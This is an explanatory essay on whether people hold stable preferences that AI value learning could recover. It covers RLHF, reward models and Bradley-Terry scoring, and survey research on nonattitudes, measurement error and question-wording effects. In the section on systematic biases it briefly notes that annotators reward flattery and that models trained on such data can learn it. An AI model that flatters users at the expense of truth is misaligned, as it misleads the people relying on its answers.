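# Do people hold stable preferences that AI value learning could recover?

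## What does value learning assume about people?

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. Companies routinely do this when building chatbots. They pay people, known as annotators, to compare or rate a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what the annotators favoured. In one public dataset of such ratings, an annotator scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had typed "Hello" and the model had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the case while checking whether annotators are consistent in their own judgements.

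The three scores average about 53, a score the annotator never gave. The annotator probably had no strong opinion of the greeting, but may instead have judged politeness one day and usefulness another, or clicked without reading. These explanations call for different fixes, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is right. The greeting itself is unimportant, but developers use the same procedure to collect judgments about political neutrality, emotional support and harm.

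### Preferences, attitudes, values and answers

Everyday speech does not separate preferences, attitudes, values and answers. A person has a preference when they would rather have one thing than another. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a single object, such as a politician or a tone of voice. Values are broader standards, such as honesty or kindness, that a person applies to many objects. An answer is an event, such as a click, a number or a sentence typed into a box, and it is the only one of the four that other people can see.

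Suppose a user asks whether his novel is any good, and an annotator compares two replies, one blunt and the other kind but somewhat vague. She values both honesty and kindness, and mildly dislikes harsh criticism. She would rather he got the kind reply, so she clicks on it. A developer who sees only the click wants to infer her preference from it, and then her values from that preference, but either inference could be wrong. She might have clicked on the kind reply only because it was on the left. Or she might have preferred it only because this user sounded fragile, and the same two values would have led her to choose the blunt reply for a more confident writer.

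### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known method for value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. RLHF has three steps.

An annotator usually first sees a prompt with two responses and marks which is better, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these grades to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. Both responses may be wrong, since the preferred one only has to be better than the other. Developers can also turn ratings of single responses, like the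 three scores for "Hello", into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one, even though no annotator compared the two. Collecting this data is expensive, and Lambert treats a contract of about half a million dollars, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, as a small one.

The second step is to train a reward model, a model that gives any response a single score. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical case. The developers took an existing language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that outputs one number, and adjusted the whole so that preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones. To connect scores with choices they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

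P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If A is ahead by 1.1, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 gives about 75%. A lead of 2.2 gives about 90%. Adding ten to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to another score.

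Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose four annotators compare responses A and B, and three choose A. The gap between the scores that makes this outcome most probable is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). A wider gap would make the three votes for A more likely, but it would make the one vote for B so much less likely that the four votes together would be less probable. Training fits the reward model to many pairs at once, and the model has to learn features of the text that let it score responses no annotator has seen.

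In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators take no part in this step, but the reward model was trained on their earlier clicks, so those clicks influence how the language model responds to prompts that none of them read.

### What the score is supposed to be

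Economists would call u a utility, a number that ranks options by how much a person wants them. In RLHF, u is supposed to measure how much the people who compared the responses value each one. *Nemotron-Cascade* makes a weaker claim, treating the score as a proxy for the "quality" of a response.

A developer who uses even a modest u has to assume something about people. If an annotator picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no three numbers can reproduce those choices, since uA would have to be greater than itself. The formula also ties the strengths of different choices together. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.2 and people should choose A over C about 90% of the time, which they may or may not do. Lambert's teaching slides, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, list several problems with real preferences: they drift during and after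 labelling, they depend on context and framing, they can be circular when the options are complex, and they have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number.

A more basic ambiguity is whether the probability reflects disagreement between people or wavering within each person. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 75 would always choose A and 25 would always choose B, while in another group of 100, each person has a three in four chance of choosing A. If everyone is asked once, both groups produce about 75 votes for A, and the fitted gap is 1.1 in both cases. But only the first group disagrees, since everyone in the second leans weakly towards A. Asking everyone again would distinguish the groups. Nobody in the first would change their answer, while about 37 or 38 people in the second would, if each answer is independent of the last (0.75 × 0.25, counted twice because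 the switch can go in either direction).

Survey researchers use the term "response instability" for the share of people who answer the same question differently when asked again, though nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can seldom calculate it from RLHF datasets because most of the widely used ones lack repeated items, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But someone with no preference at all can produce the same 75%. An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response will click on A 75% of the time if A appears on the left 75% of the time.

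### Three assumptions

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a developer who treats these scores as human preferences assumes that each annotator has a preference about the response they are shown, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

Most of the debate within AI research has been about how to pool different people's preferences. In a growing body of work on "pluralistic alignment", researchers argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in values, and that a majority vote or an average discards minority views. Their remedies include separate reward models for different people and models that represent the spread of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this work also assumes people have preferences to pool or keep apart. A personal reward model doesn't help someone who scores the same greeting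 10, 50 and 100, because that person has no settled view for it to represent.

That seems logically right, but its importance depends on how often the assumptions fail, and they clearly don't always fail. Ghafouri and colleagues think that the pipeline works tolerably where annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold lasting views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. A choice between a working recipe and a garbled one plausibly meets all three conditions, while a choice between two ways of answering a question about abortion may meet none.

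A developer could also argue that RLHF needs no theory of what is in people's heads, because it only has to predict which outputs people will approve of and lead to a product that users like. That is probably enough for choosing the tone of an email. The defence weakens once a developer describes the result as human values, or relies on it in situations far from the ones in which annotators made their choices. A prediction of approval under one wording and screen layout carries over to others only if something in the person stays the same.

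### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Psychologists and survey researchers describe these failures in terms of reliability and validity, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same person agree, and validity is whether an answer measures what the researcher takes it to measure. The annotator who rated "Hello" gave unreliable answers. Another annotator might take "helpful" to mean "informative" and mark down every reassuring reply to a grieving user because it contains few facts. This annotator would give the same answers next month, so the answers would be reliable, but they would be a poor measure of helpfulness if the developer had emotional support in mind. A retest would not expose the problem, as Ghafouri and colleagues stress, so someone would have to ask the annotator what they took "helpful" to mean.

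Errors also differ in whether averaging cancels them. Suppose a person's real opinion of a response is 70 out of 100, and each rating is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten too low. The average of 100 independent ratings is typically off by about one point, since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Suppose instead that every annotator adds five points to a response because it is long. This error is systematic, so the average stays five points too high however many ratings a developer collects, and more ratings only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

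Lambert names several systematic biases in preference data. Annotators tend to favour longer responses and certain formatting, they give too much weight to how a response begins, and they reward flattery or agreement with their own opinions even when that makes the response less truthful. A model trained on this data can learn these biases.

Flattery is hard to classify as measurement error, though. If people really do enjoy a flattering answer, their clicks may accurately reflect their preference, and the developer may wish they had a different one. Measurement error is the gap between an answer and the respondent's true position, so the concept assumes that a true position exists. If a person had no view before being asked, there is no true position for more careful measurement to approach.

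### Where developers rely on elicited preferences in 2026

Annotators' comparisons are only one form of elicitation, which means any procedure that gets people to express a preference. Some developers now write down the behaviour they want and consult the public on the text. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. The comparison was not fully independent, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. The company also acknowledged that participants judged cases in isolation and that its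 methods did not capture how principles shift over time.

Written principles then feed back into training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target for training and evaluation, and says it has changed as the company learned about users' preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, states that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not address. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so an AI system does some of the comparing that annotators used to do. Researchers also use value surveys, the large questionnaires that social scientists give to national populations, as a standard against which to compare a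 model's opinions.

Personalisation raises the question for a single user. ChatGPT has custom instructions and a memory, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of a person's preferences. Business customers can also tune models to preferences in bulk. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how to do this with pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so that the model learns subjective preferences that are hard to define with specific labels. Human choices are also used to evaluate models. On the public site Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie.

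Outsiders cannot easily tell how much all this still depends on human comparisons. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so developers can reward a model for being correct without asking anyone what they prefer. In other areas, AI-generated feedback has replaced some human comparisons. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

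The share may well be falling, but it is falling fastest on tasks that matter least to value learning, such as solving equations, where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a reply about euthanasia was fair. OpenAI makes much the same point in its March account of the Model Spec, arguing that intelligence alone does not settle which ethical trade-offs to make. AI judges also depend on human judgment, to the extent that they learned their standards from human comparisons or apply principles that people wrote and revised in light of public feedback.

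## Do unstable answers mean that people have no opinion?

An annotator who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no opinion of it, or she may have one that the rating task measures badly. Political scientists have debated these two possibilities since the 1960s. Their data are better than most AI developers' because they asked the same people the same questions more than once.

The argument began with a panel, a sample of Americans whom the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed three times, in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Each time, interviewers asked them about policy, such as whether the federal government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse (1964) reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10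 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early dispute, points out that the national totals hardly moved, so if a third of the country had really changed its mind, the changes in opposite directions would have had to cancel almost exactly.

The timing of the changed answers also didn't fit real changes of opinion. Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the older answers should have been worse predictors. Survey researchers usually measure the steadiness of answers with a correlation, which is 0 when the first answer is no help in predicting the second and 1 when it predicts the second perfectly. If the correlation is 0.3 over two years, two more years of the same drift should reduce it to 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

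People gave stable answers when asked about their party. Smith puts the two-year correlations for the policy questions at 0.3 to 0.5. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) reports that the figure for party identification in later American panels has typically been between 0.75 and 0.85. These figures are not strictly comparable, but party was also far more stable than any policy in the original panel. Converse thought this ironic, since a party is in theory only a means to the policies its supporters want.

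Among the policies, answers were most stable on school desegregation and the fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing. They were less stable on foreign aid and least stable on the question about power and housing.

### The black and white model

Converse proposed that on any one issue the public divides into two groups, one that has a firm opinion and gives it every time, and one that has no opinion and answers as if flipping a coin. Survey researchers call the second group's answers nonattitudes. Converse called this a "black and white" model because it leaves no grey area for people who merely lean one way or are changing their minds.

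The model is crude, but it makes exact predictions. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be a coin-flipper, so the switchers' 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. The rest are a mixture of people with firm opinions and coin-flippers who landed on the same side twice, in proportions that can be calculated from the number of switchers. For the power and housing question, Converse calculated that the correlation between 1958 and 1960 answers should be 0.00 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest. The observed correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

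No other issue fitted the model so well. As an example of a poorer fit, he gives 0.07 and 0.35 where the model requires 0.00 and 0.47. He had picked power and housing for the first test because it suited the model. The subject was remote from most people's lives, and little happened in those years to change the views of those who did care about it. For the other issues, he supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds, but he admitted that no decisive mathematical test could confirm this.

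If the model is right, each issue has its own "issue public", the people who have a real opinion about it. Converse estimated that the issue public for power and housing was less than 20% of the electorate, and that none of the eight he examined was a clear majority. Different issues mostly engaged different people, though more people than chance would predict belonged to all eight issue publics or to none. Someone might follow policies on race and ignore foreign aid, for example. So it would be a mistake to sort people into those who have opinions and those who don't without specifying the issue.

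Converse also argued that the wording of the questions was not to blame for unstable answers. He used the open-ended parts of the interviews to identify people who cared enough about a subject to bring it up unprompted. Their answers on that subject were much more stable and began to approach the stability of party identification, even though everyone was asked the same questions.

He estimated, from how well politicians' answers matched their votes, that 18 in 20 congressmen would keep to the same side over two years. Smith objects that none of the politicians was interviewed twice, and that their questions often differed from the public's. The guess has held up fairly well. Later studies asked both groups identical questions and found politicians and other elites much steadier than the public, as Freeder and colleagues note.

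### Opinions about laws that do not exist

A more direct way to catch people answering without an opinion is to ask about something nobody could have an opinion on. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. According to Smith, 33% of their Cincinnati-area sample took a side anyway. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions", according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short notice about his work from the university. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% of a national sample offered opinions on them.

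Two-thirds of the Cincinnati sample did not take a side, and some of those who did may have felt they had little choice. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked about three invented issues in a split-ballot experiment, which gives different respondents different versions of a question, and then repeated the experiment. They concluded that people answer such questions largely because of pressure from how the question is asked and how the interviewer handles a "don't know".

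*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that people in Britain who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to evaluate policies that did not exist. People who knew more about politics were less likely to do so, but this effect was weaker. The link with interest was stronger when the question about interest came first, perhaps because people who have just told an interviewer that they follow politics find it awkward to say that they have never heard of a policy.

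These answers are not random, however. One of Schuman and Presser's obscure bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Smith explains that many respondents thought it was a measure against inflation and supported it because they opposed inflation. Their attitude to inflation was real, and a person who reasoned this way in March would probably reason the same way if asked again in October, so she would appear to have a stable opinion about a bill she knew nothing about.

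So the invented laws prove that many people will answer a question without having an opinion on it, as Converse's argument requires. They don't support his claim that such people answer at random, or show how often people answer without an opinion on real issues, where the evidence is harder to interpret. In one study that Smith reviews, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. In a national Gallup poll, 96% gave an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, while a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced. Such ignorance suggests that some people had no real opinion but doesn't prove it, since a person can oppose any minimum wage on principle without knowing the current one.

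If people without opinions lean the same way, they can also change the overall result. In *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, Cobb and Nance (2011) surveyed 663 adults in North Carolina, where import competition had hit the textile and furniture industries hard. They asked whether the United States should join more regional trade agreements, and 51% chose "neutral". Among the rest, slightly more were opposed than in favour. The researchers then pressed the neutral people to pick a side, which produced a majority in favour. Among the 17% who said they thought about trade often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one.

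Some of the neutral people may have been torn, although most of them said they rarely or never thought about trade. Even among people who thought about it at least occasionally, opinions on trade had no obvious effect on voting plans. The two candidates for the Senate that year took opposite positions on trade, but 61% of the agreements' supporters in this group and 61% of the opponents planned to vote for the candidate who favoured free trade.

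### "Don't know" and the effort of answering

One remedy is to let people say that they have no opinion. Schuman and Presser found that when interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. Smith cites a similar experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, which asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7% without the offer and 22.4% with it.

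Asking people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is can't be the whole remedy, because the Michigan interviewers had already done this. They had also told people that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on everything. Converse found the instability among people who had said they did have an opinion.

The option also wrongly removes some people who have thought about both sides and cannot decide. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers noted what kind of "don't know" each person gave, and 45% of these answers came from people who were ambivalent. In the 1956 Michigan survey, about a third of the people who did not take a side were unsure or thought it depended, while about 60% said they had no opinion.

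Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviews later experiments and finds that adding a "no opinion" option does not make the remaining answers more reliable, as it would if the option simply removed people who were answering at random. When interviewers press people who chose "no opinion" to answer anyway, those people express valid views that predict other things about them. Whether someone says "no opinion" to a particular question also depends a good deal on chance.

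Krosnick's explanation is that answering a question well takes more effort than many people make. A person has to work out what the question means, search her memory for anything relevant, combine what she finds into a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the available answers. Krosnick calls settling for less satisficing, a term he borrows from Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing a person goes through every step carelessly, while in strong satisficing she skips the search and the judgement and picks an answer that looks reasonable. Satisficing is more likely when the question is difficult, when the person has less ability or practice in thinking about such things, and when she is tired or sees no point in the survey.

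On this view, "no opinion" is often the easiest answer. People choose it more often towards the end of a long questionnaire, though they probably have as many opinions as they had at the start. Agreeing is also easy. Krosnick reports that, on average across seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while only 10% disagreed with both. When people rate values such as equality, freedom and happiness one at a time, they can save effort by calling all of them very important. Ranking the values prevents this, and rankings are generally more reliable than ratings. Once researchers exclude people who give everything the same rating, ratings are as valid as rankings.

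Satisficing makes both unstable and stable answers harder to interpret. A person who gives unstable answers may have an opinion but not bother to look for it. Stable answers can come from a habit of agreeing rather than a settled view, since the tendency to agree with whatever the question states is fairly steady, with a correlation of about 0.75 over a month. Krosnick acknowledges a difficulty for the theory. If lack of motivation leads people to agree, they should agree more often with statements on topics they consider unimportant, but they don't.

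### Are the questions to blame?

Converse attributed most of the instability to the people answering, whereas Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed it to the questions. Achen modelled each answer as a person's true position plus an error caused by vague questions and answer categories. When he applied his estimates of this error to Converse's data, it accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency.

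Someone with firm opinions could plausibly change her answer to the question about power and housing. Suppose a woman wants the government to run the electricity supply but stay out of housing. In 1956 she thinks mainly of houses and agrees that the government should leave power and housing to private business. In 1958 she thinks of her electricity bill and disagrees. Her two opinions have stayed firm throughout, but no answer to the question expresses both.

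With only two interviews, researchers cannot separate real change from random fluctuation, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out. (They themselves trace much of the instability to which reasons happen to come to mind.) With three interviews it becomes possible, given some assumptions. The sociologist David Heise published a simple formula for it in 1969. Write r12 for the correlation between the first and second answers, r23 for the second and third, and r13 for the first and third. Then

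reliability = (r12 × r23) / r13

Suppose that errors are independent from one interview to the next, and that the reliability, R, is the same each time. Then each observed correlation is the correlation between people's true positions multiplied by R. If true positions change step by step, their correlation from the first to the third interview is the product of the correlations for the two steps. So r12 × r23 contains R twice and r13 contains it once, and dividing the first by the second cancels the true correlations and leaves R.

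If r12 and r23 are both 0.4 and r13 is 0.32, the reliability is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. The correlation between people's true positions in neighbouring interviews is then 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Opinions have therefore changed somewhat, and the questions measure them poorly.

In Converse's data, the four-year correlations were about as high as the two-year ones, and he concluded from this pattern that most people had no opinion. The formula implies instead that people's opinions were perfectly stable. If all three correlations are 0.3, the reliability is 0.3 and the correlation between true positions is 0.3 / 0.3, which is 1.

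But random answers from people with no opinion lower R just as a vague question does. Freeder and colleagues decline to use this family of methods because it treats noise from every source as measurement error. Smith makes a related complaint about John Pierce and Douglas Rose, two other critics of Converse, who held that stable attitudes lie beneath variable answers. He argues that anyone who starts by distinguishing attitudes from answers will take all variation in the answers as confirming that distinction.

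Researchers therefore looked for evidence outside the correlations. If vague questions cause the unstable answers, people who know a lot about politics should waver about as much as people who know little, but if missing opinions are the cause, the knowledgeable should be much steadier. Robert Erikson, who reanalysed the Michigan panel in 1979, called this "the key issue of the controversy". He and Achen both found little difference between the groups, which favoured the vague-question explanation. Other researchers found differences, though often not large ones.

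### Why three interviews cannot decide

An example helps explain why the dispute lasted so long. Suppose a question has two equally popular sides, and 35% of people switch between any two interviews, as in Converse's data.

If 30% of the public had a firm opinion and 70% flipped a coin at every interview, half of the coin-flippers, or 35% of everyone, would change their answers from one interview to the next.

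In another possible public, everyone has an opinion, but the question is so vague that each person gives the answer that matches their opinion only 77.4% of the time. The chance that a person gives different answers when asked twice is then 2 × 0.774 × 0.226, which is also 35%.

The correlation between any two interviews is 0.3 in both publics, and a third interview doesn't help tell them apart. In one public, 30% of people have firm opinions and never switch, while the other 70% answer by coin flip. A quarter of the coin-flippers give the same answer three times by luck, which adds 17.5% and brings the share who never switch to 47.5%. In the other public, everyone has an opinion but the question is noisy, so each answer matches the person's opinion with probability 0.774. The share who never switch is 0.774³ + 0.226³, which is also 47.5%. In both publics, the remaining 52.5% divide equally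 among people whose odd answer came first, second or third. The two sets of data are identical, so no statistical method could distinguish them.

Converse's own test cannot tell them apart either. In both publics the correlation between the second and third answers is 0 among people who switched earlier, and 0.46 among people who did not. His near-perfect fit is good evidence that people were not gradually changing their minds. It is much weaker evidence that most of them had no opinion. (The match is exact only when the two sides are equally popular. When they aren't, the patterns differ a little.)

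Converse addressed part of this in a footnote. He considered the possibility that the question meant a great deal to his "random" respondents but left each of them split exactly 50-50 between the two sides, and dismissed it as "patently absurd". He added that the data could be explained without people who had a 60% to 90% chance of picking a given side. That is true, but everyone in the noisy-question public has such a chance, and that public produces the same data.

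The two publics do come apart if researchers keep asking:

| Number of interviews | Never switched: 30% firm, 70% flip coins | Never switched: everyone picks their own side 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 5 | 34% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 8% |

Four interviews are barely enough, since the margin of error in a panel of 1,000 people is about three points. Freeder and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, who used better data and a more elaborate model. They fitted a mixture of different kinds of respondent to a panel with four interviews, and their results were more consistent with Converse's view than with Achen's.

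Two or three interviews are even less useful for identifying which people have opinions. Suppose a researcher credits an opinion to everyone who gave the same answer three times. If 70% of the public answer by coin flip and the rest always give the same answer, she will credit 47.5% of the public with an opinion, including 17.5% who have none. If instead everyone has an opinion and the question is noisy, she will be right about the people she picked but will wrongly conclude that the other half or so of the public have no opinion.

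Collecting more answers helps when people have an opinion but the question measures it noisily. The majority of nine answers would then identify the right side for about 97% of people. But nine answers from someone who is choosing at random will also produce a majority, and it won't reflect a preference.

The calculation that ten interviews would settle this relies on each answer being independent of the last, but people remember what they said and think about what they were asked. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out the connections. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were more consistent with one another. Interviewing people repeatedly to find out whether they have opinions could therefore lead them to form some.

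### Averaging many questions

Researchers can also reduce noise by asking many different questions about the same subject and averaging the answers. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 and found that people's average positions in broad areas of policy were stable. They concluded that most people have meaningful views, which single questions measure badly.

Averaging a person's answers to several questions gives a more stable result than using one answer, and this effect is easy to reproduce. Freeder and colleagues used a panel of Americans who were asked in 1972 and again in 1976 about taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 on average for a single question and 0.61 for all four averaged together.

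But averaging removes random noise from any source, as Freeder and colleagues point out. Suppose that researchers ask each of the two imaginary publics ten questions on one subject. In the coin-flip public, the 30% with firm opinions take the same side on all ten, while the other 70% flip a coin for each. The flips largely cancel out, so the coin-flippers' averages bunch in the middle, and most of the variation in averages across the public comes from the people with opinions. The correlation between averages at two interviews is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/10), or about 0.81, the same as in the noisy-question public. A correlation that high therefore doesn't prove that the public has settled views, because 70% of the people could have none.

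The averages can also mislead about individuals. Freeder and colleagues find that people who don't know where the parties stand often take strong positions on single questions, some far to the left and some far to the right, so averaging their answers makes them look like moderates.

### Who gives steady answers?

Freeder and colleagues thought the earlier comparisons of knowledgeable and ignorant people had measured the wrong kind of knowledge. A person can name the chief justice and still not know which party wants higher taxes on the rich. Converse had called the relevant knowledge "what goes with what", meaning which positions belong together on the left and which on the right. To measure it, Freeder and colleagues used American and British panel surveys that had asked people to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. They counted someone as knowing an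 issue if she placed the left-wing party or candidate to the left of the right-wing one in both interviews.

Answers were much more stable among people who knew where the parties stood. On scales of four economic questions, the correlation between interviews averaged 0.34 for people who placed the parties correctly on none of the issues and 0.82 for people who placed them correctly on all four. By comparison, using four questions instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.45 to 0.62. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation rose only from 0.57 among people with the least general political knowledge to 0.67 among those with the most, which may explain why Erikson and Achen had seen so little difference.

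The researchers also compared each person's answers across issues. Someone who knew where the parties stood on one issue but not on another was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of the first issue. Carefulness with surveys, age and education cannot explain this difference, because they are the same for both issues. The effect was about twice as large when the person's initial view agreed with their party's.

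Freeder and colleagues conclude that the instability is mainly in people's opinions and that, on many issues, only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views. The share was higher in Britain, at about 60% in the mid-1990s. People who could not say where the parties stood still had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. *Social Groups as the Source of Political Belief Systems* (2022) reports that Americans who know which social groups support and oppose a policy are also more likely to keep the same position on it.

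This is the best evidence so far against the view that questions alone are to blame, since the same questions produced steady answers from some people and erratic answers from others, even after averaging. It doesn't fully settle the argument, because people who know where the parties stand also know what phrases like "guaranteed jobs" mean in political debate, so the questions are less vague to them. A defender of Achen could say that less informed people have opinions but haven't understood the question. Converse had already remarked that reliability doesn't depend on the question alone. Once both sides accept that, part of the disagreement is about whether to describe the same erratic answers as a lack of opinion or a failure to understand the question.

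Steady answers can also be hard to interpret. Freeder and colleagues take no position on whether knowing the parties' positions leads to stable opinions or the reverse. Some people care about an issue and choose a party that agrees with them. Others adopt whatever their party supports, or recite it because it is the first thing that comes to mind when an interviewer calls. If the party changed its policy, people who cared about the issue might leave the party, while its followers would change their answers. Until then, researchers could not tell the two groups apart by asking the same question again.

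## Why do wording and question order change the answers?

A person who answers a question the same way every time may still answer differently when the question changes slightly. Researchers study this with split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign people to different versions of a question. The groups should hold much the same opinions, so a large difference in their answers must come from the question.

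### Asking in a different order

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send news home. Interviewers first asked another group whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Most of this group said it should, and 73% of the group then agreed to admit communist reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute such changes to a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just claimed a right for their own side find it harder to refuse it to the other, and they may not have thought about fairness until they heard the earlier question.

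The effect persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2020, Peyton, Huber and Coppock asked Americans the questions online for *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), and 45% of those asked about Russian reporters first would admit them. Support was 25.4 points higher among those asked about American reporters first, according to the corrected figures in *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*, compared with an average difference of 30.5 points in earlier experiments.

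The wish to be fair can also reduce support. In a 1947 experiment, 23% of Americans would let labour unions contribute to political campaigns when that question came first, but only 16% would after a question about contributions from businesses. Support for business contributions rose from 14% to 24% when the question about unions came first. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and nine other countries. American support for union contributions was 43.4% when that question came first and 37.8% when it came second. Across countries, the effect appeared where people favoured one group over the other, but not in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people viewed the two much alike and so had no favouritism to correct.

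A third question-order effect has also lasted, but its explanation looks weaker. Stark and colleagues asked Americans whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. When this question came first, 65.0% said yes, compared with 54.8% when it followed a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Perhaps wanting no more children seems a weaker reason after people have considered a birth defect. That should happen only where people find a birth defect the more compelling reason. But in Denmark, where more than 90% accepted either reason when asked about it first, support for the woman who wants no more children still fell by about ten points.

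### Changing the words

*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts an experiment, published by Donald Rugg in 1941, in which 75% of people said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later confirmed the difference. About a fifth of the public would apparently refuse both to allow the speeches and to forbid them, even though a government that doesn't allow a speech forbids it.

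Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed that the people whose answers depended on the wording were mostly indifferent. Someone who doesn't much care about the speeches sees no reason to endorse or ban them, so she says no whether she is asked to allow them or to forbid them. Their four experiments with 1,008 German adults, reported in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, supported this explanation.

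Americans support more government spending when a survey asks about "assistance to the poor" than when it asks about "welfare", and this is one of the most dependable effects in political science. The General Social Survey has asked some people whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on welfare, and asked others the same question about assistance to the poor. Peyton and colleagues collected the results from 1986 to 2018. The gap appeared in every year they list and averaged about one standard deviation, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Twelve online surveys in 2020 all reproduced the effect, at a little under half that size. Inattentive respondents might explain the smaller gap. The pandemic probably doesn't, because earlier online surveys had found a similar one.

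Even when the question stays the same, the answer options can affect the result. In their survey on trade agreements, Cobb and Nance pressed people who had chosen "neutral" to pick a side, and the side that had been behind moved ahead. A survey without a middle option would have counted these people as supporters or opponents from the start.

### Four steps to an answer

In 1988, the psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski set out four steps in answering a question: understanding it, searching memory, combining what comes to mind, and mapping the result onto the available answers. Wording and order can interfere with each step. Krosnick's steps for answering a question well are much the same.

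People sometimes misunderstand what they are judging. When YouGov tested a grid of policies with the word "ban" in the heading above them, the answers divided along the expected political lines only after the researchers moved "ban" into each row. The welfare effect probably also begins with how people understand the wording. Peyton and colleagues point to evidence that people think the two labels refer to different programmes. In two of the 2020 surveys, the same people answered both questions, and the gap was about as large as when separate groups answered them. A person who wants more spending on the poor and less on welfare may therefore hold stable opinions about what she sees as two different things.

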